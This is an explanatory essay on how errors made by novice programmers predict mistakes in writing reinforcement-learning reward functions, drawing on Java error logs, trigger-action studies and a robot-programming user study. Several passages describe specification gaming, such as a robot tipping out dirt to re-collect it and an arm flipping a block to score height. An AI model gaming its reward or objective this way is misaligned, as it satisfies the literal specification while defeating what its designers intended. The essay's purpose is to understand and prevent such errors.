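# What novice programming errors predict about how people specify rewards

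## Why compare writing a reward function with writing a program?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. A person usually writes it, and training then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, whether or not the person had it in mind.

Writing a reward function resembles writing a program. In both tasks, a person expresses a purpose in formal notation, and a machine acts on the notation alone. Researchers have studied programming errors for more than four decades, but they have observed people writing reward functions in only a few studies. If the similarity extends to the causes of error, we should be able to use the programming research to predict which mistakes people make in reward functions and how often.

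### A robot that earns points for dirt

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The learner is the *agent*. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

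In a simple example, a cleaning robot is in a room of four squares that each start with one piece of dirt, and it can reach all four without moving. The state is which squares are dirty and what is in the robot's bin. On each step of a 50-step run, the robot can pick up one piece of dirt, empty its whole bin back over the squares, or wait. The owner wants a clean room and writes a reward that seems obvious: one point for each piece of dirt the robot picks up.

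A robot that picks up the four pieces of dirt and then waits earns 4 points. If it instead keeps tipping them out and picking them up again, it earns 4 points every five steps, or 40 over the run. No policy earns more than 40, so the *optimal policy*, the one with the highest expected return, includes tipping the dirt out.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole run. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that the agent maximises

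G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount rate*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the robot that cleans once has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44, and the robot that keeps tipping out its bin has about 8.35. Discounting narrows the gap but cannot close it. The two robots do the same thing for four steps, and after that one of them still earns points and the other earns none. They tie only at γ = 0, where nothing beyond the next reward counts.

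The example is an old one. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned of an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning so as to clean it up. They also gave a reason why a sensible person might write such a measure: the cleanliness of the floor is what one wants to know, but the amount of dirt is easier to determine. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of their textbook, the agent dumps the dirt it has already collected, and the suggested repair is to award a point for each clean square at each time step. In the four-square room that repair reverses the order of the two policies:

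| Policy over 50 steps | One point per piece picked up | One point per clean square per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 4 | 194 |
| Clean, tip out, repeat | 40 | 100 |

(The robot that cleans once collects 1, 2 and 3 points on its first three steps and 4 on each of the other 47. The other robot collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 0 in every cycle of five.)

Rewarding a robot for each item it collects is sometimes right. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns a point for each empty can it collects in an office. Its only actions are to search, wait and recharge, so it cannot put cans back and earn points for collecting them again. The same line of reward code can therefore be right for one robot and wrong for another, and nobody can tell which without working out what the robot can do.

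### Novices and end users

A novice programmer is someone still learning to program, typically a student in a first course. An end-user programmer writes programs to get another job done, such as a teacher who builds a spreadsheet for grades or a homeowner who sets up a heating schedule. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cited a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work. One Texas oil firm lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of a mistake in a spreadsheet formula.

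Teachers study novices' errors to teach better. In *My Program is Correct But it Doesn't Run*, Garner, Haden and Robins (2005) tried to record every problem that students in an introductory Java course asked for help with, partly to decide which topics needed more time. Studying errors has also helped people build tools. *A framework and methodology for studying the causes of software errors* (Ko and Myers, 2004) reports that an early-1980s Lisp tutoring program drew heavily on analyses of novices' errors and was nearly as effective as a human tutor. Ko and Myers's own error studies led to a debugging tool that cut debugging time by a factor of eight. These results are the main reason to hope that a list of recurring reward mistakes would be useful.

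Most people who write reward functions for a living are not novices in the ordinary sense. But Ko and colleagues define end-user programming by the programmer's intent and treat experience separately. Many research scientists program skilfully but still write programs as a means to something else. A roboticist who writes a reward function to get a machine walking is plausibly in the same position, and may have ten years of experience with Python but little practice in predicting what behaviour a given reward will produce.

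### Slips, misconceptions and systematic mistakes

An error in one person's program often doesn't help predict errors in another's. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) adopts the psychologist James Reason's distinction between errors in execution and errors in planning. An execution error under a correct plan is a *slip*, such as typing the wrong number, pointing to the wrong cell or, in a reward function, typing −1 for +1. (Reason calls execution errors inside the head, mostly failures of memory, *lapses*.) Careful execution does not help if the plan itself is wrong, as when a designer deliberately rewards the robot by the piece.

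A *misconception* is one possible source of a faulty plan. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (Eckert and Kautz, 2026) defines it as a concrete mental model of a programming concept that does not match how the concept works and so leads to errors. *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions* (Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a programming language misconception is a statement that the rules of the language are enough to disprove. Of the inventory's 198 entries, 175 meet this definition. The stricter definition also suits reinforcement learning, because it too has exact rules. For example, the robot's owner may believe that the robot will stop once the room is clean, because a clean room was the point. A few lines of arithmetic, using the definition of return, disprove that belief.

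A *systematic mistake* is one that many people make in the same form for the same reason. The reason need not be a misconception. Garner and colleagues quote a 1989 study by Spohrer and Soloway in which a few types of bug accounted for a large percentage of all bugs. Misunderstandings of the language were less common than teachers believed, and many bugs arose because students had trouble fitting the pieces of a program together.

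Researchers disagree about how firmly a person must hold an idea before it counts as a misconception. One definition that Chiodini and colleagues quote requires "a systematic pattern of errors". Eckert and Kautz object that beginners often have only fragile knowledge, which they put together on the spot to make sense of the program in front of them. The dispute matters less for prediction than it might seem, because a mistake is still predictable if a hundred people each improvise the same wrong idea once.

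Slips matter less in practice because people catch most of them. Panko describes a study in which the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation. The students noticed 83% of those unprompted, so execution errors made up only 29% of the errors left at the end. Errors in the method of solution or in higher-level mathematics were a quarter of the total but 40% of what remained, because the students caught only 48% of the method errors and 25% of the higher-level mathematical ones. Skipped steps were just 9% of all errors, but the students noticed none of them, so they made up another 29% of the final errors.

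If people who design rewards check their work the way Allwood's students did, a finished reward function should contain few typing errors but many wrong plans and omissions. This is a conjecture, since those students were doing mathematics, but it is why a comparison with programming should focus on wrong plans and omissions.

### Where the two tasks agree, and where they do not

Ko and colleagues define a program as a set of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a computing device can execute. A reward function meets that definition. It takes a state and an action and returns a number, and in current research on automated reward design it is usually written as a Python function, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

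The more important similarity is that a program and a reward function both reach the machine without the intention behind them. Programming teachers are familiar with beginners' belief that a computer understands what they mean, as another person would. *Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, a chapter on teaching programming, gives this belief's nickname as the "superbug". The corresponding phenomenon in reward design is a behaviour of the machine, which satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this "specification gaming" in *Specification gaming*. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification and regard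 the learning algorithm as having done its job.

People also discover errors in programs and reward functions in a similarly indirect way. Ko and Myers distinguish a faulty piece of code from the visible failure it may cause when the program runs, and they stress that faulty code does not always cause a failure. A fault in a reward function can stay hidden too. The owner of the cleaning robot sees nothing wrong until the robot discovers the trick with the bin during training. Designers mostly revise their reward functions in response to the behavior they see. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), research teams described how they had designed the rewards in eight publications, and in all eight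 cases they had adjusted the rewards by hand until the system learned a satisfactory policy.

Such a procedure tests only the situations that come up. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who make sure that a reward works in the training scenarios they have thought of. The agent then meets new scenarios, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, where the same reward produces behavior the designers did not want. A spreadsheet author who tests a formula on one set of figures and declares it correct runs the same risk.

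Writing a reward function also differs from writing a program. A computer executes a program as written, whereas training searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, so a small gap in a reward function can have large effects. Many programming mistakes are also specific to one language. Chiodini and colleagues give the example of using `a == b == c` to check whether three things are equal, which works in Python but means something else in Java. There is no reason to expect mistakes of that sort in reward functions, but mistakes about what information the machine has, or about how separate parts combine, are more likely to reappear there.

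A third, more fundamental difference is that a reward function is itself the specification, so there is no earlier document to check it against. Ko and Myers judge a program against its design specification and leave aside errors in the specification. Much of the research on programming likewise measured how well people carried out a task that somebody else had already defined. User studies of reward design can avoid this problem by telling participants exactly what the agent should achieve. Booth and colleagues, for example, gave 30 experts a fixed measure of success and asked them to write a reward function that would train the best agent. Such a study cannot show how well people do when they also have to decide what they want.

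Large language models now write many reward functions, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes their rewards as typically far better than human ones. People still have a role, but it has changed. The model starts from a description of the task, and in many of the methods a benchmark score determines which candidate reward is kept. Better code will not fix a mistake in the description or the score.

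### What would count as a successful prediction

People make errors in every demanding activity, so finding errors in both programs and reward functions would not confirm a prediction from programming research. Such a prediction succeeds if people who write rewards make the same mistake, for the same reason, and in roughly the same proportion as people who write programs.

Two errors count as the same mistake only if they both fit a description narrow enough that it could have failed to fit them. "Leaves something out" is too broad, because almost any faulty reward function leaves something out. "Provides for the case where a condition holds and forgets the case where it does not" is better, because one can look for that error in a program or a reward function and not find it. Even then, sorting errors takes judgement. Panko gives 90% agreement between independent raters as the usual goal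 and says 70% may be enough for an exploratory study. Two of the researchers behind the inventory of misconceptions agreed on 81% of their classifications before they discussed the rest.

A mistake in finished code doesn't show what caused it. Ko and Myers point out that what looks like a badly coded algorithm may come from a misread specification, inexperience with part of the language, misleading information during debugging or a moment's inattention, and that each needs a different remedy. The reward for collecting dirt is just as ambiguous. Its author may never have thought of the robot emptying its bin, may have thought of it and assumed the robot would understand what was intended, or may have had a sensor for dirt but none for clean floors. The code would look the same in each case. A reminder to list everything the robot can do would help an author who had overlooked the bin, but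 not one who lacked the sensor. To tell the causes apart, researchers need to record people thinking aloud, interview them, or run an experiment that removes the supposed cause and check whether the mistake goes away.

Percentages are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Spreadsheet researchers report the percentage of spreadsheets that contain an error, the number of errors in each spreadsheet, or the percentage of faulty cells, and none of these is the percentage of people who make a particular mistake. The studies are also often small. If 15 out of 30 participants make a mistake, the true percentage could plausibly lie between a third and two thirds, so "similar" can only mean that two figures fall in the same broad range. Even this loose comparison can rule out some predictions. If half of all novice programmers made a certain mistake and only 3 of 30 reward designers did,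 the prediction that the percentages would be similar would have failed, even though the mistake exists in both groups.

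## Which mistakes do novice programmers make again and again?

Some mistakes that beginners repeat have little to do with the programming language they are learning. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described three kinds found in learners from primary school to college age. Novices with a *parallelism* bug treat the lines of a program as if they were all active at once, although the computer runs them one after another. Those with an *intentionality* bug think that a program has goals and can foresee what will happen elsewhere in itself. Those with an *egocentrism* bug believe that their program contains more of their meaning than they wrote down.

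Pea traced all three to the "superbug", beginners' default assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can interpret what they write. The *human-interpreter assumption* is the same belief about any machine that takes instructions.

A mailing-list post that summarises Pea's article, *Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, includes one of the test programs. The program first checks whether a variable called Size equals 10 and prints "Hello" if it does. It then counts Size up to 10, printing each value. The computer checks Size only once, before the counting starts, but 8 of 15 high-school students in their second year of programming predicted that "Hello" would appear after the 10.

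A human assistant would do what those students expected. If you say "if we get to ten guests, call me" and then ask the assistant to count the guests, they remember the first instruction while counting.

With only 15 students, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Pea attributes the wrong answers to a belief that the computer has a hidden mind, but the students' reasons can't be determined from their answers. Some may have credited the computer with understanding, while others may have taken "if" to mean "whenever", as it often does in speech.

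Eckert and Kautz provide somewhat more direct evidence in their taxonomy, which draws on earlier studies and on their own tests and interviews with students in introductory courses. Some students think that something other than the condition, such as the programmer's intention, can determine whether the computer runs a branch of a program or how often it repeats a loop. These students work out what a program is for and then assume that it does that. The taxonomy doesn't count these errors, and it covers only reading programs, but people who write a program also have to read it back and predict what it will do.

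### Ordinary words with exact meanings

People give each other step-by-step instructions for years before they write their first program. Programming languages use words from those instructions, such as "if", "else", "while", "and" and "or", but each word has a narrower meaning in code.

In most languages, the computer checks an `if` statement's condition once, when it reaches that line. Eckert and Kautz list several other readings. Some students believe that the computer keeps checking in the background and runs the branch as soon as the condition becomes true. Others believe that it repeats the branch until the condition stops being true, or that it checks the condition in hindsight.

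Students misread `while` in a similar way. The computer checks a `while` loop's condition only between rounds, but some students expect the loop to stop in the middle of a round as soon as the condition fails. The word has that meaning in a recipe, where someone told to stir while the sauce is simmering stops when the simmering stops.

Beginners also misunderstand what happens when a condition is false and the program has no `else` branch. The computer moves on to the next line, but some students think that the program ends, and others that it goes back to the beginning. Still others treat the next line as if it were the `else` branch. So a programmer who leaves out the false case may have a definite but wrong belief about what the machine will do by default, rather than having forgotten the case.

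### A heating rule, minute by minute

In *trigger-action programming*, people control devices and online services with rules of the form "if this happens, do that". It is closer to reward design than a typical Java exercise is, because someone writing a rule names a condition for the machine to watch for, much as someone writing a reward function names a condition that earns points.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, distinguished two types of trigger. A *state* lasts for some time, such as a window being open, and an *event* happens at a moment, such as a window opening. Actions also differ, since sending a message is over at once but a heater stays off after someone switches it off. In their two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a given behaviour.

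Suppose a homeowner wants the heating to follow its usual schedule but stay off while the window is open. The owner writes the rule "If the window is open, turn the heating off." One morning, the heating is running when the owner opens the window at 8:00. The schedule sends its next "on" command at 8:10, and the owner closes the window at 8:30. The result depends on how the system treats the trigger.

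| Time | What happens | What the owner wants | Trigger as an event | Trigger as a state, checked every minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Window opens | Off | Off | Off |
| 8:10 | Schedule sends "on" | Off | On | Off again within a minute |
| 8:30 | Window closes | On | On | Off |

If the trigger is an event, the rule acts once, at 8:00. By 8:10 the window is already open, so there is no new event, and the heating runs for twenty minutes with the window open. At 8:30 the heating is on, as the owner wants, but not because of the rule. An owner who checked only at 8:05 and 8:35 would conclude that the rule worked.

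If the trigger is a state, the rule overrides the schedule for as long as the window is open. But the owner wrote no rule to turn the heating back on when the window closes, so the house gets colder until the next "on" command.

The obvious fix is to add a second rule, "If the window is closed, turn the heating on." With state triggers, this rule keeps the heating on all night, because the window is closed nearly all the time. With event triggers, the heating still comes on at 8:10 while the window is open, and closing the window at midnight now turns the heating on. A person would have understood from the first rule that the owner wanted the heating on exactly when the schedule calls for it and the window is closed.

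A second window adds a problem with "and". The owner might write, "If the kitchen and bedroom windows are open, turn the heating off." In ordinary English, this can mean that either open window is enough, but a logical "and" requires both to be open. The owner wants the heating off in three of the four combinations of open and closed windows, but the rule turns it off in only one.

Different wording may not help people much in telling events from states. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" may have been no better than the generic "if" at helping them distinguish the two.

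The two rewards for the cleaning robot differ in the same way as the two kinds of trigger. Picking up a piece of dirt is an event, and a square being clean is a state. An owner who thinks these describe the same achievement has no reason to expect that rewarding the robot for picking up dirt will lead it to tip out its bin.

### Five and a half million Java mistakes

Small studies can suggest why people make mistakes, but they cannot show how common each mistake is. For that, the best evidence comes from Blackbox, a project that records the work of consenting users of BlueJ, a program for beginners learning Java. Brown and Altadmri (2016), in *Novice Java Programming Mistakes*, analysed two years of these records, covering more than 900,000 users and almost 100 million compilations. (In a compilation, a program called a compiler translates the user's code into a form the computer can run,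 and reports an error if it cannot.)

Brown and Altadmri searched for 18 mistakes and found about 5.5 million instances, two thirds of which came from just three of the mistakes. They also measured how long each instance stayed in the code, and recorded 1,000 seconds for any that lasted longer or that the user never fixed. The table lists some of the mistakes.

| Mistake | Instances | Median time to fix | Does the compiler report it? |
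|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched brackets or quotation marks | 1,862,000 | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Wrong type of input to a method | 1,035,000 | 59 seconds | Yes |
| No return value in some cases | 817,000 | 38 seconds | Yes |
| `=` (assign) in place of `==` (compare) | 406,000 | 113 seconds | Yes |
| `==` used to compare pieces of text | 274,000 | 1,000 seconds or more | No |
| Stray semicolon after a condition | 109,000 | 387 seconds | No |
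| `&` in place of `&&` | 62,000 | 1,000 seconds or more | No |

The mistakes that survive are mostly the ones that no error message points out. In *37 Million Compilations*, Altadmri and Brown (2015) found that in the first of the two years, the four mistakes on their list that the compiler accepts had the four longest median times to fix. A mistaken reward function is similar, since it usually runs without an error message and training proceeds normally.

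The third row of the table is the most relevant to reward design. A Java method that promises to return a value must return one in every case. A beginner might write the following method for an entrance fee:

```
int fee(int age) {
    if (age < 18)
        return 0;
}
```

The method lets children in free but doesn't handle adults. In the one-year data, a little over a fifth of users (57,129 of roughly 265,000) made this kind of mistake, about six times each. Altadmri and Brown suggest that mismatched brackets are probably accidental, whereas repeatedly leaving out a return value more likely reflects difficulty with the order in which a program runs. The logs cannot confirm this, because nobody asked the students what they were thinking.

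The Java compiler rejects the fee method until it handles adults. Reward functions rarely get such a check. Many start at zero and add points for particular conditions, so any situation the author did not consider earns zero without warning.

The logs contain only mistakes that software can detect without knowing what the program is for, so a tidy program that solves the wrong problem does not appear in them. The list of 18 mistakes also came originally from teachers' reports of common errors, and teachers are poor judges of how common errors are. When Brown and Altadmri asked 76 educators to rate how frequent each mistake was, the average correlation between an educator's ranking and the real one was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One educator of about median accuracy ranked mismatched brackets, the most frequent mistake, joint thirteenth. Educators with more years of teaching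 were no more accurate. One mistake on the list, putting the condition of an `if` statement in curly brackets, occurred only 284 times in two years. Lists of "common reward mistakes" that rest on experts' impressions may be unreliable too.

### Which errors fade with practice

In Brown and Altadmri's data, bracket errors made up a shrinking share of each user's mistakes over the first ten weeks, and users got faster at fixing them. Users showed little or no improvement in the time they needed to fix the other frequent mistakes. They may still have been learning, because they were probably writing harder programs as their courses went on.

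In *From Bugs to Breakthroughs*, Just, Schantong and Siegmund (2025) followed 13 students through seven Java assignments in a second programming course. Using automated tests and manual checks, they found 710 errors in 67 submissions and sorted them into three types. *Syntactic* errors break the grammar of the language, and *semantic* errors misuse its constructs, for example by using a variable that does not exist. A program with a *logical* error obeys the rules of the language but does not do what its specification requires. For example, a program for finding prime numbers might accept 4. By this definition, almost every reward mistake that matters is a logical error.

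Syntactic errors were rare from the start, since most of the students already knew another language. Semantic errors fell from 111 in the first assignment to 8 in the last. Logical errors first appeared in the second assignment and were the most frequent type from the third on. They fell steeply, from a peak of 105 in the third assignment to 15 in the last, although Just and colleagues describe them as "consistently present". The errors also changed with the course material. Students made mistakes with linked lists when the course introduced them, and then with trees and graphs when it reached those.

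One subtype, "incomplete logic" in a function, did not fade in this way. Just and colleagues recorded it 11 times in the second assignment, 10 in the third and 14 in the fourth. It nearly disappeared in the next two but accounted for 12 of the 15 logical errors in the last. All of these errors were in finished work that students handed in for grading.

The study is too small to support precise rates. Two students made 70% of the errors in the second assignment, and one of them stopped submitting after the third, so part of the decline comes from struggling students dropping out. The students could also use code from the web or from generative AI. Still, the results fit the pattern in the much larger Java logs, where practice quickly removes errors in notation but errors in logic return whenever the problem is new. Writing a reward for an unfamiliar robot is also a new problem, even for an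 experienced programmer.

### Firm beliefs or improvised guesses

Pea called the conceptual bugs persistent, but Eckert and Kautz object that beginners' knowledge is often fragile. They argue that physics students may arrive with firm beliefs about the world, whereas most beginning programmers start with little or no knowledge of programming and can hold several partly correct ideas at once.

It is hard to infer a student's belief from an answer, because a student with a misconception can still answer correctly, and what looks like one strange error can be two ordinary ones combined. In one test question, Eckert and Kautz gave students a loop that prints 10, 6 and 2. Students who think that the computer subtracts before it prints predict 6, 2 and −2. Students whose only misconception is that the computer runs the first round without checking the loop's condition still predict 10, 6 and 2.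 Students with both misconceptions predict 10, 6, 2 and −2.

Repetition would be better evidence of a firm belief. Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *McMining*, point out that one faulty program cannot distinguish a misconception from a slip. Their example is a student who writes a loop with Python's `range(n)` as if it counted from 1 to n, when it actually counts from 0 to n − 1. The student may misunderstand `range` or may have typed `i` where `i + 1` was needed. The more programs by the same student contain the error, the more likely the misunderstanding becomes. (The mailing-list summary of Pea's article contains a similar puzzle. Its writer typed the counting loop with `range(10)`, which stops at 9, so Size would never reach 10.)

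Al-Hossami and Bunescu then tested whether language models could identify misconceptions from sets of four to eight programs. The best model reached 82% accuracy when it analyzed each set as a whole and 69% when it analyzed the programs one at a time and took the most common answer. But three of the six model configurations did slightly or clearly worse with whole sets. The test cannot settle the dispute about stability, because the researchers had a language model plant a single misconception throughout each faulty set, which made the artificial students consistent by design.

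The data on real students are not decisive either. Brown and Altadmri chose not to separate misconceptions from slips, because doing so would have required knowing how many chances each user had to make a mistake. Just and colleagues found that no student had more than one submission with a very high number of errors. This suggests that the students' knowledge was shaky but improved quickly, though they may have received feedback between assignments.

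Both sides may be right about different mistakes. Beginners have no experience with semicolons or `range`, so they probably improvise their ideas about them. But they have used "if" and "and" all their lives, and they have nearly always given instructions to listeners who understood what they meant. Mistakes that come from these habits should be more stable than mistakes about notation. They are also the most likely to carry over to reward functions, because the habits do not depend on Java or Python.

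### Four predictions for reward design

The first prediction is about *missing cases*. Designers will write a reward for the condition they have in mind and provide nothing for its opposite, as the homeowner did with the closed window. Experienced designers are likely to do this too, since incomplete logic was still common at the end of Just and colleagues' course. A little over a fifth of Java beginners left out a return value at least once in a year, and incomplete logic made up about a fifth of the logical errors in the second course. These figures give only a rough idea of how often to expect missing cases, because neither is the percentage of people who omit a case in a single task. Still, if only one or two designers in 30 overlooked an important opposite case, that would count against the prediction.

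Designers are also likely to write *steps in place of outcomes*, describing how to do a task when the system needs only the desired result. Someone who wants a robot in the next room might give it points for approaching the door and turning the handle, so a robot that finds the door already open would earn fewer points. The evidence for this prediction is indirect, because Java requires programmers to write out steps and the Java studies could not have recorded doing so as a mistake. The prediction assumes that people carry old habits into a new notation. Just and colleagues saw something similar when students who knew C moved to Java. The students had little trouble with basic rules that the two languages share, but a lot with concepts that had no direct counterpart. A fair test has to allow for designers who reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent may learn too slowly if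 it earns points only at the end.

*Everyday readings of logical operators* will probably appear wherever a designer translates a sentence into arithmetic. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot wants the room to be "clean and quiet" and awards one point for each. A silent robot in a filthy room then gets half of the maximum score, although the owner would consider it a failure. Multiplying the two scores would give points only when both conditions hold. Designers will probably also confuse events with states, for example by rewarding the moment a door closes when they want the door to stay closed. The evidence is stronger for "if", "when" and "while" than for "and" and "or", so timing errors are the more reliable prediction.

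The *human-interpreter assumption* is the hardest of the four to test because it can produce the same code as a missing case, as with the reward for each piece of dirt. To tell them apart, a researcher could inform designers that the robot can empty its bin, then ask them what it will do. A designer who had overlooked the bin should change the reward, while one who makes the assumption should keep it and explain that the robot is supposed to be cleaning. If designers hardly ever give that explanation, their faulty rewards need another one, even if the rewards look just like novices' programs. The closest thing to a base rate is Pea's 8 out of 15, which comes from students predicting what someone else's program would print.

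## Do the same mistakes appear when novices state goals instead of steps?

To test the four predictions directly, researchers would have to give people the same tasks, ask some to write ordinary programs and others to write rewards, and compare the errors. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*. They recruited 409 people online to program a simulated household robot. About a third had some programming experience, but only 8% had any experience with reinforcement learning.

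### One robot and four ways to program it

Ayalew and colleagues asked participants to program a robot by dragging labelled blocks into place. The robot worked in a home with a kitchen, a bedroom, a playroom and a porch. They randomly assigned each participant one of four formats and three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to someone who might be in any room.

| Format | What the user writes | Correct programs | Average length |
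|---|---|---|---|
| Step sequence | Actions in order, with loops and conditions | 72% | 6.2 blocks |
| Trigger-action rules | If-then rules, in any order | 68% | 10.2 blocks |
| Full specification | Goals, plus the actions and states the robot should consider | 51% | 8.7 blocks |
| Goals only | Goals | 60% | 2.8 blocks |

The full specification contained the main parts of a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. In the goals-only format, the software filled in every possible state and action.

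Participants could run a program and watch the robot before submitting their work. The researchers then simulated each submission and counted it as correct only if it worked in every trial. For tasks with varying starting arrangements, they ran five trials with random arrangements. The full-specification group did significantly worse than each of the other groups. The goals-only group did significantly worse than the group that wrote steps, but did not differ significantly from the group that wrote rules.

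Users in the two goal groups gave each goal a high, medium or low priority instead of a numerical reward, because Ayalew and colleagues worried that numbers would overwhelm people. The software turned these priorities into 5, 3 or 1 points for every state in which the goal held, and the robot looked for the policy with the highest discounted return. This is a simplified form of reward design, in which users decided which states earned points and which earned more, but not how many points.

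### A toy that stays in the kitchen

In one tutorial exercise, the robot has to move a toy from the kitchen to the playroom. Suppose someone describes the job in steps, first finding the toy and then being in the playroom with it:

```
High:    I am in the kitchen AND a toy is in the room
Medium:  I am in the playroom AND a toy is in the room
```

A person would follow these as instructions. But a robot that starts in the kitchen already earns 5 points per step. At the study's discount rate of 0.92, a reward of r on every step has a return of r/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5r, so staying in the kitchen is worth 62.5. Being in the playroom with the toy is worth at most 37.5, even if the robot could get there instantly, so the best policy is to stay in the kitchen.

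The correct program, which the tutorial teaches, contains only the outcome:

```
High:    I am in the playroom AND a toy is in the room
```

Swapping the two priorities would also fix the faulty program. The kitchen would then be worth 37.5 and the playroom 62.5, minus a little for the trip. So a list of steps sometimes produces the right behaviour, depending on how many points each priority label stands for.

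The tutorial may have led people towards the faulty version. In another exercise, the robot had to bring in coffee and then mail, so the instructions gave the coffee goal high priority and the mail goal medium. Someone who concluded that "high" means "first" would give the most points to the earliest step.

### What was wrong with the faulty programs

The study's *Supplementary Material* gives the number of people who made each mistake. The percentages below are shares of the faulty work in each format, and one person could make several mistakes.

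| Mistake | Steps | Rules | Full specification | Goals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to anticipate the environment | 13 (48%) | 18 (45%) | 13 (25%) | 23 (46%) |
| Steps in place of outcomes | – | – | 20 (38%) | 17 (34%) |
| No clear priority | – | 2 (5%) | 12 (23%) | 15 (30%) |
| Goal ignores what the robot can sense | – | – | 12 (23%) | 10 (20%) |
| Misuse of "and" | – | – | 4 (8%) | 6 (12%) |
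| Necessary states or actions left out | – | – | 26 (49%) | – |

The top row is the best evidence so far that novices omit cases when specifying rewards, as they do when writing programs. In one task, either coffee or mail would arrive, each with its own destination, and several participants programmed the robot to move only one of them. A goal can also omit cases. "I am in the bedroom and coffee is in the room" delivers the coffee only if the person is in the bedroom, whereas "a person is in the room and coffee is in the room" works whichever room the person is in.

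The percentages for steps, rules and goals are almost identical, but more people made mistakes with goals. If each group had about 100 members, roughly 13 of those who wrote steps overlooked a case, compared with 23 of those who wrote only goals. The goals-only figure is close to that for Java beginners, about a fifth of whom left out a return value, although the Java errors were counted over a year of work rather than three short tasks.

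The full specification has a lower percentage in the top row, but half of its faulty work had a different gap. Zhao, Littman and colleagues, an overlapping team, expected this gap in an earlier proposal, *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*. They gave the example of a robot that people bully in public, where a user would probably think of the bullies and the robot but forget that bystanders also matter.

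The second row supports the prediction that people will state steps in place of outcomes, because these participants had just learned that a goal is a desired state and had built correct goal programs under instruction. It does not show why they stated steps, which could have come from old habits of giving instructions or from the exercise with the coffee and the mail.

Misuse of "and" was less common but also survived instruction. A quiz in the goals-only tutorial asked whether a goal with two conditions is satisfied when only one of them is true, and participants who answered incorrectly received feedback. According to Ayalew and colleagues, people had trouble telling "and" apart from the priority levels. One task asked for a robot that stays in the kitchen but leaves whenever a person comes in. The obvious goal is "I am in the kitchen and no person is in the room". The correct version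 has two goals, with "no person is in the room" at high priority and "I am in the kitchen" at medium. If points add up when both goals hold, the two versions give these rewards per step:

| Where the robot is | One goal with "and" | Two goals with priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, alone | 5 | 8 |
| Another room, alone | 0 | 5 |
| Kitchen, with the person | 0 | 3 |
| Another room, with the person | 0 | 0 |

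With the single goal, the robot gains nothing by leaving when the person comes in. Its best option is to wait in the kitchen until the person leaves, which the user wanted to prevent.

Priority mistakes were probably more common than the percentages suggest. Ayalew and colleagues link them to this one task, and each participant did only three of the ten tasks, so about 30 people in the goals-only group would have had it. Fifteen people in that group failed to set a clear order.

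The remaining type of mistake concerned the robot's senses. The robot could perceive only the room it was in and remembered nothing from earlier steps. One task was to clear three pieces of mail off the porch. Stating the goal as "There is no mail in the room" is a mistake, because the robot can achieve it by walking into the kitchen. The goal has to be "I am on the porch and there is no mail in the room", even though the robot's final location doesn't matter. People who made such mistakes may have assumed that the robot knew which room they meant, as the human-interpreter assumption predicts. They may also have forgotten the unusual limit on what it could perceive.

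### How far to trust the counts

The percentages imply that 27, 40, 53 and 50 people submitted faulty work in the four formats, 170 in all, but the supplement puts the total at 147. Both totals seem too low given the rates of correct programs. With three tasks each, 409 people would submit 1,227 programs, of which about 457 would be wrong if the groups were equal in size. But 147 people could have submitted at most 441 programs, and 170 people would have had to fail nearly every task they attempted. The error counts probably cover only some of the faulty programs, so they are better for comparing mistakes with each other than for estimating how many people make them.

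Two of the researchers also sorted the mistakes together, so there is no measure of how often independent raters would agree. They chose the categories after seeing the programs, and some categories could apply only to certain formats. The dashes in the table are not evidence that people who write steps never misread "and".

The results for individual tasks don't depend on this sorting. People who wrote only goals did significantly worse on two of the ten tasks than both those who wrote steps and those who wrote rules. One task was clearing the porch, where the correct goal includes a location that seems irrelevant. The other was bringing either coffee or mail to the kitchen, whichever had arrived. A goal that joins the two items with "and" can never be achieved, because only one of them is there.

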